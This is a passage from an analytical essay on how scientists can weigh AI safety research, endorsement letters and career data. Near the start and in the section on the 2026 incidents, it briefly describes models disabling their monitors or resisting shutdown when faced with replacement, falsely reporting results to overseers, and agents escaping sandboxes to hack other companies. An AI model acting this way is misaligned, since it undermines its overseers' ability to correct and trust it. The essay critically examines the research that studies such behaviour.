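The absence of controls is probably the most serious problem. Suppose a model switches off its monitor in 10% of runs after reading that its owners plan to replace it. If it also does so in 9% of runs that don't mention replacement, the threat explains almost none of the behavior, and the result is little evidence of self-preservation. Likewise, a model that resists being shut down after an experimenter tells it to reach its goal at all costs may just be following instructions.

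The paper also raises a concern, quoted in Transformer, that most of the research comes from a small, overlapping group who already believed that very powerful AI was near, and who may therefore tend to over-interpret signs of "rogue" behaviour. Goldman had the same worry about biases that everyone in a field shares. Such a bias is a reason to ask for stricter experiments, but an outsider cannot tell from it which results are wrong. Researchers can still find errors in results they hoped for, as Terrace did in his own work with Nim.

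Researchers who study scheming can fairly reply that a rare behaviour can matter a great deal for safety. A model that deceives its users once in 10,000 tasks and performs 10 million tasks a day would deceive them 1,000 times a day, so even one well-documented case deserves investigation. Researchers can also rerun a model thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions, which nobody could do with the chimpanzee Nim. This makes missing controls easier to add and harder to excuse. The dispute is also partly about words, because a model that reports false results to its overseers causes them a problem whether or not it "wants" anything.

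Because of the break-ins by AI companies' agents in 2026, researchers no longer depend only on contrived tests to show that agents can act outside their limits. The break-ins don't settle the dispute about scheming, because researchers still have to infer from records what the agents were trying to do, and Summerfield and colleagues ask for more care in making such inferences.

Transformer stresses that the paper does not dismiss the risk of scheming. Its criticism is compatible with the high score that specialists gave evaluating deception in the survey, since a topic can be important enough to deserve better experiments. An established scientist who hears only that experts have compared scheming research to research on talking apes could easily conclude that those experts think the danger is imaginary.

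### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Some critics suspect that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, is a bandwagon. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to the publication Transformer. He is a prominent advocate of work on AI risk, so he was objecting to how AI safety researchers spend their effort, not to the claim that their field matters.

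Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models for years before many of the newcomers arrived. Some of these researchers complain that the newcomers seldom engage with mainstream academic venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. In *"Mechanistic?"* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who come from the older community, trace how the two groups grew apart and distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense requires a claim about what causes a model's behaviour, while the broader technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The word is also used for the community that grew up around AI safety, and sometimes for interpretability research in general.

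The last use has spread partly because the older community has found it useful to adopt the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why, with some irony: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A professor who renames an existing project this way has not necessarily changed her opinion about AI risk. Hobbhahn had noticed the same habit in Tübingen.

A group that rediscovers an old method has wasted time and owes somebody credit. A reviewer therefore has good reason to reject its paper as unoriginal, but the method works as well as it did before. Hendrycks's criticism that interpretability is a poor route to safety goes further, because if he is right, original papers would not help much either. Outsiders who hear both criticisms together may think they support each other more than they do.

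The narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" is the most useful one for an outsider because claims that use it can be tested. If a researcher claims that a certain group of components makes a model add numbers, then disabling those components should damage its arithmetic and leave most of its other abilities intact. A reader with no opinion about AI risk can ask whether the researcher ran this test, and whether disabling a random group of the same size would have had the same effect.

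The specialists in the 2025 survey gave the mechanisms of model reasoning the highest possible score for importance but only 3.50 for tractability, though very few of them rated it. Supporters and critics of the research could both cite these scores. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has effectively pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. This is better evidence against the approach than a rival's criticism, since the company had done and funded the work itself, but companies also drop projects for reasons that have little to do with scientific merit.

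### Papers, forums and speed

The complaint that safety researchers miss earlier work is partly about where they publish. Many post their results first, or only, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a forum for the "rationalist" community that Yudkowsky's writings helped form. To join the Alignment Forum, authors must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough.

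Krueger has criticised this habit from inside the field. He wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tend to give him three reasons for not publishing in machine learning venues, which Transformer lists: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are busy with other things and nobody wants to do it. None of these is an argument that peer review would make the research worse. The first also leaves out many readers, since most of the established scientists who have to decide whether the field matters don't already work with its researchers.

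Readers may also judge a LessWrong post by the other posts on the site. LessWrong carries detailed technical discussions, but it also hosts posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", and some confident claims with little evidence. Krueger has written that established academics can come away thinking its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little about a subject but feel very sure of themselves. That impression can put readers off a careful result on the site before they read the proof.

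Speed is the best argument for publishing this way. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, and Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Posting a preprint, a paper made public before review, keeps most of the speed and still reaches the academics who, as Hobbhahn had found, ignore blog posts. Machine learning researchers in general already post preprints, so a safety researcher who skips the journals is less unusual in computer science than they would be in biology.

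Peer review may also be worth less than its defenders think. The NeurIPS experiment showed that its decisions are partly random, and Transformer reports that overworked reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews. However, a noisy review can still catch mistakes. "Asymptotic Convergence" was already public as a preprint when Open Philanthropy's reviewer found the gaps in its proof. Funders could pay for more such reviews without making anyone wait for a conference.

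Close communities also make hiring more efficient. Alex Altair, who recently hired for a small research group, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. This puts capable strangers at a disadvantage, and it hurts the field if their doubts would have been useful. Funders, researchers and company staff who share offices, friends and sometimes homes in a few cities may also mistake agreement among themselves for independent confirmation.

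In an ethnography of the AI safety community, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, the community uses the same practices to recruit people and to produce the knowledge those people rely on. A student might find the subject through a forum, take career advice from its members, and then write papers on questions the forum considers important. Members also work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so an outsider may hear the same ideas from several institutions and think that each reached them independently.

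Goldman's reasoning implies that such agreement deserves less weight than the number of supporters would suggest. It still deserves some weight, because people who learned an argument from the same source can check it for themselves, and because a computer science department could also fail a test for independence. Ahmed and colleagues argue that understanding this culture is crucial to evaluating its claims. Such understanding helps readers decide how much to trust the community's testimony, but it is much less useful for judging whether a particular experiment was sound.

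Researchers at AI companies face a different kind of screening. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read papers before release, mostly for how they would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to begin. In another account, a former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If that is typical, AI companies' published work makes their systems look safer than their own researchers believe they are, and outside reviewers cannot correct for this by reading the papers more carefully.

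## Public endorsements and refusals by prominent scientists

Few scientists will ever referee an AI safety paper, but many have seen a famous colleague's name under a warning about AI. How much weight that signature deserves depends first on what the colleague signed. Four well-known statements from between 2015 and 2026 committed their signatories to quite different things.

### What the signatories asserted

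The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research on making capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". It mentioned "potential pitfalls" alongside an end to disease and poverty, but not extinction or superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio signed it, although Bengio was telling Krueger in the same period that the danger was exaggerated. It was also signed by Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory; Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI; and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. All three have dismissed the more dramatic fears.

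Eight years later, signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no remedy and gave no probability, so people with very different estimates of the risk can agree with it. Kestin and Soares put the same wording to their Harvard audience before the talk, and 93% agreed with it, although 43% thought the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was below 40%. At least 36% of the audience must therefore have agreed with the statement while putting the chance below 40%.

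The third statement, from October 2025, was about policy. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and strong public support. They disagreed about what this meant. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The statement makes scientists' agreement a condition for going ahead but doesn't specify which scientists count. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. Prince Harry also signed, which may help politically but isn't evidence that the science is right.

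In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing that progress. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One policy expert who had talked to many of them said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

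| Statement | What signatories endorsed | What a signatory could still believe |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Machines are nowhere near human intelligence |
| 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | The risk is small, and nobody knows how to reduce it |
| 2025 | Prohibition of superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it | Companies should develop other AI as fast as they can |
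| 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI development | Nobody may ever need to use them |

The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the 2026 text was deliberately vague, and approves because the vagueness attracted more signatures. Soares complained that a phrase such as "address emerging risks" could refer to a few security breaches or to the replacement of humanity. The signatories' comments differed just as widely. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao described a "deadly race" in which people must coordinate to survive. Readers cannot tell from the list of names alone which of these two opinions a signature represents.

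### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton changed his mind eight years after he signed the 2015 letter. In MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech* (2023), he says the new language models, especially GPT-4, convinced him that machines would become much smarter than he had expected. He had "suddenly switched" his views on whether they would be more intelligent than people. The magazine described the danger he saw as small but very real. He left Google partly so that he could talk about safety without worrying about the company's business.

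He has since become blunter. In October 2026 he said that people might have been "better off never developing" AI, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, though he also said he was no doomer and expected great benefits if things went well. He wants an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would require companies to show good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before they release it.

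Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI in the coming decades at 10–20%. According to the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika, Huang objected that this number came from no research and that a scientist's saying it did not make it scientific. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that he meant the number only to convey that the risk is serious. Huang has a point, since no measurement produces 10–20%, but people who act as if the chance were zero are also relying on a forecast that no measurement supports.

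Hinton has also seen a consensus in his field proved wrong. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), he recalls that most people in AI and computer science once thought neural networks were nonsense. His success with them is a good reason to listen to him on what neural networks can learn, but a weaker reason to trust his forecasts about society. Someone who was once right when the majority was wrong may also be too ready to think it has happened again.

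Bengio, who in 2016 still saw more pressing problems, says he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when he concluded that human-level AI might be years away rather than decades or more. In a video address to a Seoul conference in January 2026, reported in ZDNet Korea's *韓 반도체, 안전한 AI 핵심 인프라*, he said that AI was advancing faster than its safeguards and that researchers did not yet fully understand how to design a highly capable system that would not harm people. He has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to work on the problem. This is a stronger endorsement than signing any statement, because it also shows that he thinks useful work is possible and that he is suited to do it.

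Both men say that the technology changed their minds. Neither of these accounts gives credit to a letter or to a respected colleague.

### The scientists who still refuse

In 2018 the New York Times reported that Etzioni had told an audience that the idea of starting to worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. He said the people who worried were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that current systems were too limited to justify worrying. The blogger jbkjr quotes the Times passage in *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*.

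Etzioni was partly right about his colleagues. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 39% of respondents called Russell's problem at least very important, which is more than a fringe. But few thought it especially valuable to work on at the time, and Etzioni was talking about whether to start worrying then.

LeCun is the best-known scientist who still refuses. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, and AIwire (2023) noted that he had not signed the extinction statement. He has "zero concerns" about the incidents of summer 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed.

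An alignment researcher could accept nearly all of that. Bostrom's paperclip machine also does exactly what its owners asked, and the argument is about what happens when the request leaves something out. The two sides disagree about whether better engineering of the containers will be enough for systems much more capable than these.

Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's systems were not smart enough to control humanity. He said that no superhuman AI will appear overnight, because progress happens gradually across many areas, and that with proper standards AI development is safer than building jet aircraft (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He had also compared AI with aircraft in 2023, in JoongAng Ilbo's *AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다"…'딥러닝 아버지' 반기*, where he pointed out that decades of trial and correction had made flying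 safe. The comparison assumes that people will survive the early failures of AI and learn from them, as they did with aircraft. It is disputed whether that holds for a system that can copy itself or hide its mistakes.

His technical argument, made at the same Seoul meeting, is that predicting the next word, as language models do, works well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics but badly for the physical world. As evidence, he said that robots cannot do what a ten-year-old can and that there are no fully self-driving cars, although a teenager learns to drive in hours. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) describes his alternative, "world models" that learn physical laws and predict the consequences of actions.

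This is a serious argument against the idea that language models will soon match people at everything. It is less effective against "Pacing the Frontier", which warns about automated AI research. That research consists largely of code and mathematics, and LeCun grants that these models excel at both. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need physical skills such as loading a dishwasher.

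Other sceptics reach different conclusions from similar premises. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the prospect of superintelligence but wants intervention against the companies pursuing it, because he thinks the pursuit makes them reckless. In a poll, he would be with LeCun if the only question were whether AI might exterminate humanity, but nearer to Hinton if it were whether to restrain the companies.

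### What ten signatures are worth

A long list of endorsements could nearly settle whether a field matters if the endorsements were independent. As an illustration, suppose a scientist thinks there is a 10% chance that the field matters, and that a prominent colleague is twice as likely to endorse it if it matters as if it doesn't. One endorsement doubles the odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, which is a probability of about 18%. Ten independent endorsements multiply the original odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which gives odds of 1,024 to 9 and a probability of about 99%.

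Ten signatories who know one another and have read the same books are not independent. For *n* opinions with a correlation of *r* between each pair, a common approximation of the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *n* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. This multiplies the odds by 2^1.8, roughly 3.5, and brings the probability to about 28%. The answer is only rough, because the formula comes from the statistics of averages and is used here in an exponent, but it shows how quickly extra names stop adding much evidence. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, which is 2 here. A letter with 1,224 signatures would bring the scientist to about 31%, only three percentage points more than a letter with ten.

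Refusals are also evidence. Suppose the colleague would endorse the field with probability 60% if it matters and 30% if it does not. A considered refusal then has probability 40% if the field matters and 70% if it does not, so it multiplies the odds that the field matters by 4/7. If Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were three independent colleagues of this kind, two endorsements and one refusal would raise the scientist's probability from 10% to about 20%. Failing to sign is much weaker evidence than refusing, because many people never see the letter or never sign anything.

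The factor of two is also too high for some signatories. Yudkowsky, Soares and three of their MIRI colleagues are on the 2015 list, and they would presumably have signed whether or not the field matters, so by Goldman's test their signatures multiply the odds by about one. Readers may also give some signatures too much weight, like the reviewers who preferred a paper because it carried a Nobel laureate's name.

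Some signatories of the 2015 letter had ties to the same people and institutions. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) reports that the letter followed a private conference paid for by the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded both that institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports more than 70 signatories at the launch, including all three CSER founders and four of its advisers, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among them. These ties don't make the letter wrong, and other signatories had no such ties, but the signatures did not each represent a separate investigation.

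### Why later signatures may add little

Correlation can also arise while people are signing. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how in 1992 with their theory of informational cascades.

In a simple model, scientists decide one after another whether to sign a letter. Each has studied the question a little and formed a private opinion that is right two times in three. They start out thinking the letter is equally likely to be right or wrong, see who signed before them but not why, and toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. The first scientist follows her own opinion, so if she signs, the second can infer that it was favourable. He signs too if he agrees, and tosses a coin if he doesn't. If he signs, the third sees two signatures, which together outweigh her own opinion even if it is unfavourable, so she signs. The fourth knows that the third would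 have signed whatever her opinion was, so he learns nothing from her signature and is in the same position she was. He signs, and so does everyone after him.

A thousand signatures can therefore contain little more information than the first two. In this example, the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer two times in seven (29%), only slightly less often than one scientist judging alone (33%). This happens even though everyone is honest and makes the best use of what she can see.

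The same reasoning applies to refusals. A young researcher in 2013 who saw two eminent colleagues ignore AI risk had grounds to ignore it too, and her silence added to the apparent consensus. Because cascades rest on few private opinions, fairly modest new public evidence can reverse them, and opinion can then shift faster than the evidence alone seems to warrant.

Besides watching one another, real signatories can argue, read papers and ask why somebody signed, as Krueger's colleagues did over 66 emails. The model is too pessimistic for people who do this. It best fits a busy scientist who opens a letter, recognises three names and signs.

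A list of signatures can also grow because people who already held an opinion learn that others share it. The Center for AI Safety said that its one-sentence statement was meant to overcome the difficulty of voicing such concerns and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. If people had privately held the opinion for years and signed once they saw that others agreed, their signatures are evidence of what they think. In a cascade, people sign despite their private opinions. Both processes make a list grow quickly after famous people join, so telling them apart would require a record of the signatories' opinions from before they saw the names.

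### Who stands to gain

All the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They know these systems better than almost anyone, and many of them own shares in the companies. thezvi reproduces a count, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic may attract people who worry more, or its staff may find it easier to sign because their chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed.

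In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee, a former president of the Korean university KAIST, accepts that some of the concern behind calls for restraint is genuine, but suspects that self-interest also plays a part. He notes that rules which raise barriers before latecomers catch up favour the leading companies. LeCun also worries that large companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. Yet he told Forlini that warnings of extinction are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". A warning could frighten customers and still lead to rules that favour large companies, so LeCun's two complaints are compatible, but the second makes it harder to dismiss the warnings as advertising.

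Companies' positions on other letters tend to match their business. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private, did not sign a letter that summer supporting models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic published its own position three days later.

LeCun also has a stake. His company, AMI Labs, is developing world models, and investors have more reason to back it if language models are near their limits. That stake can't be the source of his opinion, because in 2023 he already said that he had never believed the extinction story "for one second" and that models trained on text did not know the physical world. He was then at Meta, which was promoting openly available models and had its own reasons to dislike regulation.

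Some of the people on the other side have financial and personal ties. LeCun points out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Amodei himself advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's research, though he denies being an effective altruist. Such ties are a reason to give several endorsements from this circle less weight than the same number from unconnected people. LeCun also calls Amodei "deluded", which shows how strongly he disagrees but gives no reason to agree with him.

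A statement is usually more persuasive when the speaker gives something up or takes a risk to make it. Hinton gave up a post at Google, although he was 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. In a recent documentary he says that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he has a duty to risk all of it, according to iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*. LeCun publicly contradicts the two colleagues with whom he shared the Turing Award. Both men seem to believe what they say, but that doesn't show that either is a good forecaster.

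### Whether statements change other scientists' minds

There is very little evidence that any of these statements changed what scientists think, and none of it isolates the effect of the signatories' names. The AI Impacts surveys provide the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Support for giving safety research more priority hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the extinction statement was published between them. The statement is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect on that question, unless something else pushed opinion the other way. Support rose more after the 2015 letter, but over a period of up to six years, in which much else changed.

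The change that Kestin and Soares measured at Harvard followed a talk, counterarguments and questions, so nobody can credit it to an endorsement.

On the day the letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo revised his published probabilities for how society will handle advanced AI, and said he did so largely in response to that day's news. He became more hopeful that people would act wisely, which is a belief about the signatories, but he learned nothing from the letter about the danger itself.

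The timing of a change in opinion is poor evidence that a public statement caused it, because statements tend to appear when other things are happening. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Hinton's departure from Google became public at the start of May, and the extinction statement followed on 30 May. A scientist who began to worry that June could have been reacting to any of these, or to a conversation with a student. Events were even closer together in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped and hacked other companies, one week before the employees' letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, and that he later spoke of pacing development. An event like that can lead some people to sign a letter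 and also change the opinions of people who never read it.

Some scientists find the incidents a sufficient explanation. In *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?*, the physicist Oh, a former president of Seoul National University, writes that people used to regard pessimistic predictions as abstract because they had little concrete evidence. He says the debate now feels different because advanced models have behaved in ways beyond human control. His column also begins with Amodei's call to slow down, so even he may not be able to say how much the incidents and the call each contributed.

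An experiment could separate the effect of the signatories' names from that of the sentence they signed. Researchers could randomly show half of a survey's respondents the 2023 sentence alone and the other half the sentence with its leading signatories, then ask everyone how much priority safety research deserves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in the share who favour more priority, they would need about 1,250 people in each half, slightly fewer in total than answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey. A third group could see the sentence with LeCun's reasons for rejecting it. If the names made no difference, organisers could spend less time recruiting famous signatories and more on evidence. If the effect was large, readers swayed by the names would have to consider what they had learned from them beyond the sentence itself.

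## Data on careers, funding and institutional acceptance

Moving a laboratory to a new subject takes years and may damage a scientist's career, whereas signing a statement takes a minute. Records of papers, grants and jobs show who has moved. They are less useful for understanding researchers' reasons, because someone who thinks a field matters may still be unable to join it.

### What it costs to change subject

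Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured part of the cost in *The pivot penalty in research*, a study of millions of papers published in Nature. For each paper, they counted how often it cited each journal, and compared these counts with those for the author's papers from the previous three years. If **a** and **b** are the two lists of counts, the size of the pivot is

1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

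An author's pivot is 0 if they cite the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if they cite none of the same journals. An author who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally has a pivot of 0.5.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. They call this difference the pivot penalty and found that it grew over five decades.

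Researchers whose work is going badly may be more likely to move to a new field, and their papers might have done poorly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at researchers who had outside reasons to move. Some had built on other people's papers that were later retracted. These researchers moved further than comparable colleagues, and the impact of their work fell. In 2020, COVID-19 drew scientists from many disciplines into one subject. Papers on the disease were cited unusually often, but scientists from distant fields did worse with them than scientists from nearby fields. The attention that an urgent subject attracts can thus offset some of the penalty for moving.

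How much taking up AI safety sets a researcher back should also depend on their original field. A machine learning researcher who moves from image recognition to robustness would make only a small pivot, because she still cites the same conferences, whereas a biologist would have to replace most of his references.

In machine learning, staying with a topic may even have been a disadvantage. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that, during the rise of deep learning, ICML and NeurIPS authors who stuck to their own earlier topics received fewer citations. The estimated disadvantage shrinks by only about a fifth, from 0.154 to 0.124 on the study's scale, when the study compares authors only with others working on the same topic, in the same year and at the same conference. The conferences' move away from certain topics therefore seems to explain only a small part of it. This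 need not contradict the pivot penalty, because an average over all of science can hide a different pattern in a discipline whose methods have just changed, and switching from one kind of learning algorithm to another is a fairly small change of topic.

*Become a better you* (2021) compares scientists' later papers with their own earlier ones and reports larger citation gains for those who changed direction more. This is weaker evidence that changing direction increases citations, because the study measures gains relative to the earlier papers. A scientist who goes from 2 citations per paper to 4 has gained 100%, while one who goes from 20 to 22 has gained 10%. If scientists are more likely to leave a subject after a run of poorly cited papers, and their luck then returns to normal, those who change direction will show larger gains even if the change itself has no effect.

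*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants who try to change discipline are at a disadvantage in doctoral admissions. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the target discipline seems to reduce that disadvantage by about three quarters. The evidence is only suggestive, since professors may write such letters for applicants who were already stronger. If the effect is real, a field with few professors will have trouble gaining more, because few people can write the letters. Admissions committees have some reason to be cautious, because students who changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

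### How much money moves a scientist

Grants could compensate scientists for changing subject. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how large the grants would have to be, using special calls for proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued. In each call, the agency set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children.

Myers used scientists' choices of which funding calls to enter to estimate how much extra money it takes to draw them away from their usual subjects. For every scientist and call, he computed how closely the call's aims matched the scientist's earlier publications, giving more weight to rare technical terms. He also accounted for the money on offer and the number of competitors each scientist could expect. He found that a fourfold increase in expected funding attracted a scientist about as much as a subject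 one standard deviation closer to her previous work. In dollars, this came to an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces.

One standard deviation is not very far. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. She could next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, or go one standard deviation further and test a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. Larger changes cost more. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a 30% change in a scientist's work costs about $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants.

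Most scientists never consider funding calls far from their own work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

Moving to a new topic would probably cost less in machine learning, where a group can use its existing computers, than in biomedicine, where a single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000. NIH staff also told Myers that they used these calls to fill gaps in subjects with few active grants. Scientists may have avoided some of those subjects for good reasons, so the estimates could be higher than the cost of an average move. But AI safety was also a neglected subject, and working on it could embarrass a researcher in front of her colleagues.

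Myers also tested whether the money changed what the winners studied. At the NIH, a scientific panel rates each proposal, which then competes for funds with others on the same disease. Two equally good proposals can have different chances if one part of the agency has more money that year. Myers compared scientists in this position and found that winners published more than losers, and on subjects closer to the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. He thought it might take much larger sums to change a scientist's focus permanently, but he added in the published article that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists.

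These estimates may help explain why AI safety's donors have put so much into field-building, which means deliberately creating a research field through grants, training, workshops and recruitment. The $4 million that might shift one established biologist by 30% would support 40 trainees for a year at $100,000 each, and trainees have no laboratory to abandon. But a field built this way fills up with young people, and established scientists see few colleagues they recognise in it.

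### When an eminent scientist dies

Outsiders may also stay away from a subject because they expect its leaders to resent them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens when a subject suddenly loses a leader. Their sample covered 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, and 3,076 small subfields in which those scientists had recently published. They defined the subfields with an algorithm that groups papers by technical vocabulary and ignores who wrote or cited them.

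Azoulay and colleagues matched the subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive, then compared how output changed in the two groups over the same years. They needed the second group because a subfield tends to grow and then decline whatever happens to its leaders. The timing of the deaths did not depend on the state of the subfields, and the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand, so the difference between them is probably an effect of the death. The main results also held when sudden deaths were analysed separately.

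After a star scientist died, the number of papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, total output rose by 5.2%, though this estimate is imprecise. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its mainstream questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere. Non-collaborators also published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations.

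Few of the stars could have blocked outsiders' grants or papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a leading figure. As evidence, they found that papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a star in the more highly cited half, and by a statistically insignificant 4% after the death of a star in the other half.

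A machine learning student with an idea about safety in 2013 may have hesitated for similar reasons, if the leaders of her discipline thought the subject was silly. However, Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences organised differently from theirs. Also, the outsiders they studied brought new methods to accepted questions, whereas the student would have had to defend the question itself. Even if her hesitation worked the same way, an effect of 8.6% would explain very little of the growth that followed.

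### Applicants and established scientists

Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

The number of applications is a poor guide to the number of researchers. If a programme with 100 places goes from 500 applications to 10,000, its admission rate falls from 20% to 1%, but it still trains 100 people. One person can also apply to several programmes. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese counted staff at organisations that work on AI safety and estimated that about 1,100 people worked on it full-time, some 600 of them in technical research. He estimated about 400 full-time workers for 2022, so the growth was rapid but less than threefold. A count by organisation can easily miss professors who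 spend part of their time on the subject.

Neither figure shows how many established scientists changed topic. Most people who apply for early-career training have no established topic to give up. They may have compared safety with other careers in AI, whereas a professor has to compare it with the work that her reputation, grants and students depend on. A twentyfold rise in applications could therefore occur even if almost no professors changed topic. The well-known scientists who did switch, such as Bengio, are too few to show how common such changes are.

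Publication records would allow a better count. Thousands of people published at the large machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. A researcher could take those with at least five papers and none on safety, count how many later wrote about safety, and use Hill and colleagues' measure to calculate how far each one had moved. They would also need to count moves into another new topic, such as image generation, as a baseline, because people in machine learning change topics often. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

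Faculty posts in AI safety are difficult to count because departments often advertise for a specialist in machine learning and let the new professor choose what to study. It is seldom clear from a job title whether the department wanted someone to work on safety. Demand from students is easier to see. Saphra, the interpretability researcher, told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" and that academia is not short of students. Those students need supervisors, and if Myers's results also apply to AI safety, the professors most likely to offer to supervise them are those whose work was already close to the subject.

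### Who pays

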